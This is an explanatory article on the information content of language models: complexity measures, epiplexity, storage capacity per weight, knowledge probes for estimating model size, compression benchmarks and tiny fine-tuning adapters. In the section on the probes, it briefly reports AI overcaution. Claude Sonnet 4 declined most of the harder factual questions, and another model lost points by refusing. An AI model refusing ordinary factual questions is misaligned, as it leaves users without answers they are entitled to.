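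Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. If a seed controls every random choice, the data determine the weights and the description needs nothing more. If some randomness remains, identifying the resulting weights takes extra bits, equal on average to the entropy of the weights given the data. For most published models, nobody outside the company has the data, the code or a record of the random choices, so the recipe bound shows only that such a description exists in principle.

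The bound also doesn't depend on how long the recipe takes to run. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) describes an extreme recipe that draws random weights until one setting fits all the training data. The receiver can then rebuild the network from the seed and the number of draws, without the data. If one setting in 2^1,000 fits, the number of draws takes about 1,000 bits to write down, but no computer could make that many draws.

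### Why AlphaZero seems to have learned nothing

AlphaZero generated its own training data by playing against itself, so the data add almost nothing to the length of the recipe. If the rules of the game and all the training code take up 100 kB, or 800,000 bits, and the network has 20 million 16-bit weights, or 320 million bits, the recipe is 400 times shorter than the weight file.

Doubling the number of training games adds only about one bit to the recipe, because nothing else in the recipe has to change. The recipe for an untrained copy of the network consists of the layout and a seed. The complexities of the untrained and trained networks therefore differ by at most about 100 kB, however much better the trained one plays.

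This follows from a general rule that Finzi and colleagues discuss as a paradox. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant

so running a program can't add more complexity than the length of the program itself. On this view, AlphaZero's weights contain nothing that the rules of the game didn't already imply, just as a billion digits of π contain nothing beyond a short formula.

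That is correct for a receiver with unlimited time. But AlphaZero's training took thousands of hours on Google's specialized chips, and a player who has only the rules and a minute per move can't repeat it.

### Measures that count time or remove noise

Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity adds the logarithm of the program's running time t(p), measured in steps, to its length:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

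This makes almost no difference for AlphaZero. A training run of 10^23 steps adds 76 bits, and a search of 10^200 steps would add only 664.

A strict time limit has more effect. Time-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within T steps. The short training recipe qualifies only if T is long enough for the training run. Otherwise, the shortest program may have to contain most of the weights. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure still assigns low complexity to the output of a random-number generator, because the generator is short and fast, even though an observer without the seed sees only noise.

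In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which measures the time directly. The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one:

depth(x) = min { t(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s }

A string of coin tosses is shallow, because a program that prints it is about as short as any other. The string "01" repeated half a million times is shallow too, as are the weights of an untrained network. AlphaZero's trained weights are probably deep, unless somebody finds a shortcut that avoids the training run. Logical depth therefore distinguishes the trained network from the untrained one. However, it is measured in steps, not bits, and a deep object need not contain anything useful. Encrypting a gigabyte of zeros a trillion times would probably produce a very deep file that looks like noise.

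Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the same year, tries to separate structure from noise. It looks for a set S of strings in which x is a typical member, and counts only the bits needed to describe the set:

soph(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c }

Here |S| is the number of strings in the set, and c is a small allowance. The record of a million coin tosses is a typical member of the set of all strings of that length, which has a very short description, so the record has almost no sophistication. But AlphaZero's weights also have low sophistication. The set that contains only those weights has a description as short as the recipe, so their sophistication can't be much higher than K. Removing the noise doesn't help if the measure still allows unlimited computing time.

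### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues combine a time limit with the two-part code. Their definition covers programs P that can both generate data and calculate the probability P(X) of any data X, each within T steps. Among these, P* is the one that gives the shortest total description on average:

P* minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H are the two parts of that total:

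S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the length of the best model that fits within the time limit, and the entropy is whatever that model can't predict. Coin tosses and the output of a secure random-number generator have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A simple repeating pattern has little of either.

Under this definition, AlphaZero's games can have high or low epiplexity, depending on the time limit T. If T allows some time for each move but not for the training run, a program that predicts the moves well probably has to contain something like the trained weights, so the epiplexity is high. If T also covers the training run, P* can be the short recipe, and the epiplexity is low. This resolves the paradox, but any figure for the games' epiplexity has to be given with a time limit.

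Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a trillion bits of data, that logarithm is about 40. The evidence for much larger values comes from experiments, whose results depend on how well researchers can estimate the length of P*.

The simpler estimate uses the loss curve of a training run. It takes the prequential code for the training data and subtracts the length of the same data under the final model:

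|P| ≈ Σ [ log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_final(Z_i) ]

Here Z_i is the i-th piece of data and P_i is the model just before it trains on that piece. The estimate is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. This area is close to zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. If the running example's loss averaged 0.2 bits per token above its final value over 160 billion tokens, the estimate would be 32 billion bits, or 4 GB.

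This estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. Both terms are upper bounds on the lengths they stand for, so their difference could be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues give the method some support by proving that, on average, the difference is at least as large as the description length of the weights, under a code suited to the networks that the training procedure tends to produce. The proof requires that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly and that its weights don't reveal those labels. The difference was negative for three of 99 image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-100 dataset, although a length can't be negative. All three got fewer than a quarter of their training labels right. Language models don't predict their training text almost perfectly either, so the theorem may not apply to them.

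### A student that picks its own training data

The more rigorous estimate is requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues present in full. A teacher model trains on real data, and a student model trains on samples that it generates itself. The sender and receiver both have the student and a shared seed, so they can produce the same numbered list of samples. The sender also has the teacher, and uses it to choose a sample from the list so that the chosen samples follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender then sends only the sample's number, and both sides train the student on that sample.

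Suppose the teacher is certain that the next word is "cat" and the student gives "cat" a probability of 1/8. The word turns up about once in every eight samples, so its number on the list takes about 3 bits. If the two models agree completely, the first sample will do, and it costs almost nothing even if the text is very hard to predict. In general, the cost of a step is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities Q and the student's probabilities P:

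KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [ Q(x)/P(x) ]

The student's code length is roughly the total number of bits sent over the training run. The receiver needs neither the teacher nor the real data. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times as large as this code length, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher, and it never gets shorter when the student forgets something. It is also impractical for sending a model, because finding the right sample takes about 2^KL attempts, far too many for a large batch of text. Researchers therefore calculate the message's length without producing the message.

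### What the experiments found

Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens for each rule.

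Rule 15 produces a regular pattern, which the models learned quickly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise, and the models made no progress on it, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produces recognizable shapes that move along the row and collide. The loss kept falling as training went on, and this rule had by far the most epiplexity. Yet the programs that generate the three datasets are almost identical, so the datasets have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity.

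In another experiment, they ran rule 30 for only 4 steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows. The models eventually reached the best possible loss of h bits, but the computation this took grew exponentially with h, and the epiplexity rose too. Hiding the cells takes one extra line in the program that makes the data, but the model has to learn to infer what the hidden cells could have been, which that program never does.

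More computing time can also make the best model shorter. On rule 54, some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models did better. Their epiplexity rose as computation increased, probably because they were learning more of the moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule over and over. AlphaZero is like the direct models because it cannot search exhaustively.

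Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million weights. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, even though the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact values of pixels.

Qiu and colleagues found that for language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the requential code takes about 1 bit per weight, and less per weight as the models get larger. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes, even though the number of weights, and so the size of the file, grew about a hundredfold. An ensemble of several models also had a shorter code than a single model with the same loss. Larger models have shorter codes partly because decoding them uses more computation, and Qiu and colleagues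 think that smaller models might also compress further if the code could use as much computation on them.

At 1 bit per weight, a student with the layout of the running example would take up about 1 GB, compared with 4.25 GB for the 4-bit file. This figure is an extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had around a billion weights. It also assumes 160 billion tokens of training data, and a model that trained for longer would have a longer code. The receiver would have to repeat the student's entire training run to unpack the 1 GB file.

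## What a model's size predicts about its abilities

The codes above measure how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. Researchers can also train a network on information of known length and measure how much of it the network retains. This gives the network's storage capacity, usually stated in bits per parameter (weight). Capacity links a model's size to how much it can remember, but the evidence on how size relates to reasoning or writing code is quite different.

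### How many bits a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on short biographies of invented people, the method that Paudel and Sheshappanavar later used to measure what quantization destroys. A program picked each person's details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. The details of one person therefore contain

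log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

The names also add information, because a model has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. With 10 million people, each name adds log₂(160/10) = 4 bits, and the whole set, including names, contains about 516 million bits.

Using the method described earlier, Allen-Zhu and Li count the bits a trained model has stored and divide by the number of weights. They also prove that the weights must have room for at least about as many bits as the total they count. The proof works only for random data, because someone could build a fixed list of answers into the network's layout, leaving nothing for the weights to store.

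When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the fullest models stored a little over 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with 1 million to 500 million weights, whatever their depth and width. It held even when Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, which many researchers think store a transformer's facts. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the fullest models stored about 1 bit per weight.

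Morris and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, in *How much can language models memorize?* They trained models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can only predict them by memorizing them. Part of the difference probably comes from what each experiment counts. In a random sequence, every token counts as information. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each detail to the right name, but only the names and details count towards its score.

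That can't be the whole explanation, because an experiment without any English also came out close to 2. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, trained tiny transformers on random facts of the form "subject, relation, object", with one token for each. For each set of facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could learn all of them, where width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token. They tuned the training settings carefully and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. The smallest width d for N facts followed the formula

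d ≈ 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

For large N, one extra unit of width therefore lets a network hold about 44% more facts. This exponential growth seems to contradict the idea that each weight stores a fixed number of bits.

The contradiction disappears when the count includes every weight. The largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 subjects and objects, and a network of width 19 learned it. The layer had 4,617 weights, but the table that represents each token by 19 numbers had about 316,000. The facts contain 49,920 × log₂ 16,640 ≈ 700,000 bits, or 2.2 bits per weight. Over the six largest sets, the figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19. These networks had to get every fact right, which may be one reason they stored fewer bits per weight than those of Morris and colleagues.

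At 2 bits per weight, the running example could store 16 billion bits, or 2 GB, which is an eighth of its file size. That would be enough for the details of about 336 million people, excluding their names. It could store 1 GB at 1 bit per weight and 3.6 GB at 3.6 bits. Even at the highest of these rates, a full model would use less than a quarter of its 16 GB to store this kind of information.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a model with 7 billion weights, is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Together these have about 20.5 billion words, so 14 billion bits is less than 0.7 bits per word. Storing the exact text would take about 87 billion bits, at Llama 2's rate of 0.71 bits per character and six characters per word. The estimate therefore depends on a guess about how much of the text is knowledge rather than wording.

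### What happens in ordinary training data

Real training data mix facts with a lot of other text, which can greatly reduce how much useful information a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one part useful biographies and seven parts junk. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. At that rate, the running example would hold about 50 MB of useful facts instead of 1 GB. With 1,000 repetitions, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of every useful text cut the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, which a model can learn to treat as a sign of reliable facts.

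*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports sudden jumps in how much models memorized when they were trained on web text mixed with invented biographies. Models below a critical size memorized very few of the biographies, and models above it memorized most of them. The share of biographies in the mix had a similar threshold, below which even very long training produced almost no memorization. The paper's explanation is that rare biographies do little to reduce the loss, so a model with limited capacity memorizes them only when it has capacity to spare.

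So 2 and 3.6 bits per weight are best read as upper limits. A model trained on ordinary text probably stays below them, and the requential code's length of about 1 bit per weight supports this.

### Estimating a model's size from rare facts

If larger models know more facts, a test of factual knowledge might reveal a model's size even when its developer keeps it secret. Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI (not the Li who co-authored the biography study) built such a test in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). The test has 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the founding year of a small museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

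Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by trying them on six models of increasing size, from one with half a billion weights up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model got it right and the second didn't. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six models could answer. A model's score is its average over the seven tiers.

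For 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the size. With N in billions of weights, the fit is roughly

score ≈ 24% + 15.9% × log₁₀ N

The fit has an R² of 0.91, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. By this formula, a model the size of the running example should answer about 39% of the questions, and a model ten times as large about 55%.

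Capacity grows in proportion to a model's size, but the score grows only with the logarithm of size. Li explains this by how often facts occur on the web. A few facts are very common, and rarer facts are more numerous. Each model learns facts down to some level of rarity, so reaching the next level takes many times more capacity.

Li presents the method as a lower bound on size, since storing facts takes weights. But the questions alone give almost no bound. At about 9 bits per answer, Li's estimate for a founding year, all 1,400 answers contain about 12,600 bits, which a network with 6,300 weights could store at 2 bits per weight. The estimate works only if a model that stores these facts also stores a vast number of equally rare ones. That assumption is reasonable as long as the questions stay out of the training data, but it makes the method a statistical comparison with known models rather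 than a proof.

Some of the trend also comes from how the questions were selected. Li discarded about 15% of the candidates because one of the six models got them right while a larger one got them wrong. This was reasonable, since such questions are often ambiguous, but it also removed cases that count against the rule.

The estimates are rough even where the rule works. When Li left each open model out of the fit and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The 90% interval extends about threefold in either direction, so a score of 39% is compatible with anything from 2.5 to 26 billion weights. Only two of the open models used to fit the curve have about a trillion weights or more. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion weights, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

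Refusals can distort an estimate much more than that. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the formula, that gap of 21.5 points implies a more than twentyfold difference in size. Most of the gap probably comes from refusals, because the test gives no credit when a model declines to state a fact it could have given. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model.

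### Criticism of the probes

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Sturb and LawrenceC reran Li's code and found two serious faults in the first version. Li's paper said that a tier's score could fall below zero when points were subtracted for wrong answers, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. This raised small models' scores the most, because they guess a lot, and it made the estimates for the largest models much too high. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for example because several researchers had the same name. With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion weights to 1.5 trillion.

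Li accepted the criticism and replied that an AI agent had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without any review. Li also tried twelve combinations of scoring rules and reference models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion weights. The earlier figures come from a revised version, which doesn't penalize wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is still three times the critics' estimate, which they didn't consider reliable either.

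A model's score depends on its training data as well as its size. For the most prominent institutions and places in the test, models answered 73% of questions about names correctly but only 47% of questions about founding years. Most texts that mention a famous bridge give its name, but few say when it opened. A model trained on more local history would look larger on this test than it is.

### Total and active weights

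In the simplest language models, every weight takes part in processing every token. Many recent models instead use a design called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small part of the network selects a few of them for each token. The total number of weights determines the size of the model's file, while the much smaller number of active weights, those used for a given token, determines how much arithmetic each token takes.

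The total number of weights seems to predict factual knowledge better than the number of active weights. Among the 41 models of this type in Li's study, total weights accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active weights for 41%. As the critics pointed out, the contrast is weaker than it looks, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active weights, and a trend is hard to see over such a narrow range. In the first version of Li's study, predictions of size from active weights were typically off by a factor of 1.69, compared with 1.49 for total weights.

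Allen-Zhu and Li provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained models with 32 experts on their biography dataset. Each token used only 8.8% of the weights, so if capacity depended on active weights, it should have fallen to about an eleventh. It fell by a factor of only 1.3. An expert that is inactive for most tokens can still store facts used for the others.

A mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion weights, 8 billion of them active, would do about as much arithmetic per token as the running example, but its file would take up 160 GB and its capacity would probably be several times as large. Comparing the two models by file size rather than arithmetic per token would reveal this difference.

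### The Densing Law

Facts are only part of what a model can do, and small models have improved rapidly at other things. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They define the density of a model as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of weights that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same benchmark scores. Its density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a model with 4 billion weights that does as well as a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. In a comparison of 29 open base models, the highest density available grew exponentially. It doubled about every 3.3 months according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), while Li uses 3.5 months.

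Taken literally, doubling every 3.3 months means a twelvefold gain in a year. At that rate, a model with 650 million weights would match the running example's scores a year after the example came out, and one with 52 million would match them a year later. This seems implausible for anything except scores on particular benchmarks.

Other figures suggest a slower pace. Li mentions the common observation that a 2026 model with 7 billion weights matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. That is a tenfold gain in about three years, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would give more than a thousandfold gain.

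Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's ability in absolute terms, so they use relative density on well-known benchmarks. Sturb and LawrenceC object that the reference family consists of very small models that the researchers trained themselves, and that the analysis doesn't control for some obvious alternative explanations, such as computing power. If developers train small models for longer every year, the models will improve even if nobody finds a better way to pack ability into weights.

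Still, the improvement on reasoning tests is real and large. GPQA Diamond is a set of very difficult graduate-level science questions. Li found that scores on it rose by about 2 percentage points a month among open models of the same size. At that pace, a model with 33 billion weights would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size released a year earlier.

### Compression rate and size

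A benchmark covers a limited set of tasks, and its questions can leak into the training data. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) avoid much of this problem by testing how well models compress text newer than the models. They collected 7,000 samples of news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code in July 2026. Like Delétang and colleagues, they calculated a raw compression rate, which doesn't count the size of the weights, for each of 80 base models.

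The rate falls as models get larger. With P for the total number of weights in billions, the best fit is

compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328

and it has an R² of 0.915. A model with 8 billion weights should compress the text to about 7.1% of its size, and one with 80 billion to about 6.2%. The constant suggests that no model of this kind would get below 5.3%, however large. That number is an extrapolation, though, since the largest model in the test had about 36 billion weights, and a fit to only the best models at each size gives 5.0%.

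Models that compress text better tend to score higher on benchmarks. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported an almost linear relationship on tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Tan, Li and Shen ranked their 80 models by how well they compressed scientific papers and code, and found that this closely matched the ranking by MMLU accuracy. The correlation was −0.88, which is negative because a lower compression rate is better. Some of this relationship is expected, because larger models do better on both. The correlation doesn't show that two models of the same size will differ on a benchmark whenever they differ in compression.

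The results also allow a rough check on the Densing Law. Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with 7.2 billion weights, had an average compression rate of 7.02% over the 14 types of text. Qwen3.5-4B, from February 2026, has 4.2 billion weights and a rate of 6.98%. The size needed for this level of prediction therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 in nearly two and a half years. The law's doubling every 3.3 months would have cut it by a factor of about 400. The newer model also had the advantage of training data from closer to the date of the test.

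Benchmark scores can rise much faster than compression improves, partly because a small gain in prediction may be enough to get many more answers right. A model's measured density therefore depends on the test used. The newer model might be hundreds of times as dense as the older one by one test, but less than twice as dense by another.

### Do facts and skills scale differently?

Li proposes that some measures improve much faster than others because skills are compressible and facts aren't. A fact such as a founding year has to take up space in the weights because nothing else implies it, whereas a skill such as algebra is a general procedure that developers can find shorter ways to represent. On this view, scores on reasoning tests should rise over time for models of a fixed size, while scores on factual tests should stay the same.

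To test this, Li added the release date to the formula for 100 open models that came out between September 2023 and June 2026:

score = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

If the Densing Law applied to facts, a month of progress would raise scores as much as making a model 2^(1/3.5) times as large. With β₁ at 14.9 points, β₂ would then be 14.9 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured value was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there was no detectable gain. Sturb and LawrenceC ran many checks on the corresponding result in the first version, including one that allowed for differences between developers, and it held in all of them.

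Li then ran the same analysis on developers' published scores on four other tests, including SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Test | Open models | R² with size | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's probes | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
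| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 |

As the proposal implies, the more a test depends on reasoning, the faster scores rise at a fixed size, and the less accurately size alone predicts the score. However, only ten models had published SimpleQA scores, and SimpleQA is the only factual test apart from Li's own. Part of the rise on the other tests could come from developers training on similar questions.

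Compression is a partly independent test because it doesn't involve any questions. The table compares the compression rates of the two models from the previous section on some of the text types. A lower rate is better.

| Text | Mistral-7B (2023, 7.2 billion weights) | Qwen3.5-4B (2026, 4.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| English encyclopedia | 7.78% | 8.49% |
| News | 8.03% | 9.05% |
| English fiction | 9.87% | 10.65% |
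| Mathematics papers | 6.59% | 6.41% |
| Computer science papers | 7.47% | 7.07% |
| Python code | 5.24% | 4.83% |

The smaller, newer model is better at code and at most kinds of scientific paper, and clearly worse at English encyclopedia articles and news, which are full of names, places and dates. Li's proposal fits these results well, except that the newer model is also worse at fiction, where checkable facts matter much less. A simpler explanation would be that its developers used more code and scientific text in training. Tan, Li and Shen found the same division across all 80 models: those that did unusually well on scientific papers tended to do so on code, and those that did unusually well on news tended to do so on fiction. A model's performance on news, relative to its overall level, barely predicted its performance on code.

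The theory also doesn't explain why factual scores have stayed flat. A founding year may need 9 bits no matter how a model is trained, but a 16-bit weight can hold 16 bits, and the best models in the biography experiments stored only about 2 bits per weight. They still stored about 2 with 8-bit weights, a quarter of the theoretical limit. Better training could therefore, in principle, fit several times as many facts into the same file. The flat trend means that developers haven't managed this or haven't tried, and it could end if they succeed.

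Some facts can be compressed. Basareh and colleagues included relations that work in both directions, as "sibling" does, so half of the facts followed from the other half. Networks learned these sets at a smaller width than random sets with the same number of facts. They also needed less width when one relation combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent", but only after careful tuning of the training settings. With simpler tuning, these facts needed as wide a network as random ones.

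Many abilities depend on both kinds of information. Answering a GPQA question, for example, takes both reasoning and a good deal of chemistry or physics knowledge. The proposal describes well how open models changed between 2023 and 2026. It also gives a sensible rule of thumb that size is a fair guide to how many rare facts a model knows but a poor guide to how well it reasons, especially when the models come from different years. It doesn't yet divide a model's weights into a part for facts and a part for skills, and nobody can say how many of the running example's 8 billion weights belong to each.

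### Training length, thinking time and search

Two models of the same size can know very different amounts because one trained for longer. In the biography experiments, showing a model each fact 1,000 times instead of 100 doubled the number of bits it stored. Size is therefore a better predictor of knowledge among models with similar training. A commenter on the critique of Li's work suggested that developers may lose interest in very rare facts and use the capacity for reasoning instead. In that case, knowledge tests would increasingly underestimate the size of new models.

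Time to think helps less with recalling facts. Li compared 30 pairs in which the same model answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning raised the score in 18 of them, and the average gain was 2.3 points, equivalent by the formula to making the model 1.4 times as large. The gain was greatest on questions of medium difficulty and vanished on the hardest ones, which suggests that reasoning only helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Some results were far from the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11, probably because it refused more often.

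A model's size is less predictive of its performance on calculations with many steps, because each token of written working gives the network another pass through its layers. A small model that writes out long working can therefore outperform a larger one that answers immediately. Comparing models by size on a reasoning test reveals little unless both were allowed the same number of tokens for working.

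Search tools weaken the link between a model's size and the facts it can supply. A model that can look up a founding year doesn't need to store it, and its answers depend on the database as well as the weights. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 27 GB of text at six characters per word, so a copy would take up more space than the running example's own file. Li thinks the models in the study answered from memory, because none got more than about 28% of the hardest questions right, and a model with a working search tool should have done much better.

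## How few bits separate one behaviour from another

To get a new behaviour, developers usually fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. Fine-tuning means training a base model a little further on a narrower task. Someone who already has the base model needs only the changes, so the relevant length is the conditional one, which is the number of extra bits needed to specify the new behaviour given the 16 GB file.

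Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define this length for a task T, a target score δ and a base model with weights θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { |P| : P scores at least δ on T when it can read θ }

As with K, any program P that reaches the score gives an upper bound. P can contain a prompt, some training examples or an adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes the base model's behaviour without changing its original weights.

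### An adapter of 13 numbers

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, corrects each table of weights W by adding the product of two thin tables. Even the thinnest version trains about 3 million numbers for Llama-3-8B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got by with 13. (John Morris also led the study that found a capacity of 3.6 bits per weight.)

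Their method, TinyLoRA, uses a standard technique called singular value decomposition to split W into simple patterns, ordered by strength. It keeps only the two strongest patterns. A 2 × 2 table is enough to say how to remix them, and TinyLoRA builds that table by adding up fixed random tables P₁ to P_u, each multiplied by a trainable number v:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the two patterns. A receiver can recompute them from the base model and regenerate the random tables from a seed, so the sender needs to transmit only the trained numbers. Several weight tables can also share the same trained numbers. The base model in the main experiment has 28 layers with seven weight tables each, or 196 in total. When each group of up to 16 tables shares one number, there are 13 numbers to train.

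Morris and colleagues trained these numbers by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the correct solutions more likely. The model got 91% of new problems right with 13 numbers and 95% with 120. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, which is about one part in 615 million of the running example's file.

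According to the abstract, the base model has 8 billion weights, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 7.6 billion. More importantly, the paper gives two different scores for this model before training. The score in the text is 76%, which would mean the adapter added 15 points. A table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one, so the gain may have been only about 3 points.

The harder tests leave more room for improvement. For these, Morris and colleagues trained on about 8,500 more difficult problems.

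| Numbers trained | Average of six tests | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 25.7% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 27.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 37.1% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 38.6% |

On average, training just 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from training every weight, and training 196 gave 87% of it. But training 13 numbers hardly helped on Minerva Math.

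In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA more widely, across ten models and 2,098 training runs. On Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, an adapter of four numbers raised the MATH-500 score by 6.9 points when trained with reinforcement learning and by 10.3 points with their own search method. But the model generated those answers with some randomness. When it always picked its most likely next token, adapters of up to four numbers found by the search method added at most 2.4 points on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K, where the model already scored 88.0% without an adapter. Much of the gain may have come from making the model pick its most likely tokens more consistently, rather than from improving its mathematics.

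The results were weaker on other models. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, reinforcement learning with up to four numbers gained at most 1.9 points. On instruction-trained models, including the one Morris and colleagues used, Kulkarni and colleagues couldn't distinguish the gains from noise.

### Better base models need fewer numbers

Small language models had shown a similar effect years earlier. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned models by training a set of numbers, each of which moved all of a network's weights at once along a fixed random direction. They call the fewest numbers needed to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning the intrinsic dimension of the task. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 numbers to reach that level when judging whether two sentences mean the same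 thing. Urdshals and colleagues give this model 335 million weights, though a memory estimate in the 2020 paper implies about 355 million.

The 90% is a share of the final accuracy, not of the improvement. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85%, the target is 76.5%, and random guessing on a yes-or-no question already gets 50%.

At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up about 6,600 bits. The older, smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 numbers for the same task. As Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model from scratch, the count for each of six tasks kept falling, even though the model never saw data from those tasks. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer numbers. Because the tasks stayed the same, the lower counts reflect what the base models had already learned.

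### What an adapter can hold

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorize random tokens and measured how much information they stored. On a base model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable number, while the model itself stored 3.95 when all its weights were trained. On two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the smallest adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable number, and those figures were still rising when training stopped.

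These adapters had at least 12,000 numbers each, so the rates may not apply to the TinyLoRA adapter, which has 13. If they do, it could hold 26 to 44 bits of arbitrary information, about enough for one eight-digit number. It certainly couldn't hold the answers to 7,500 word problems.

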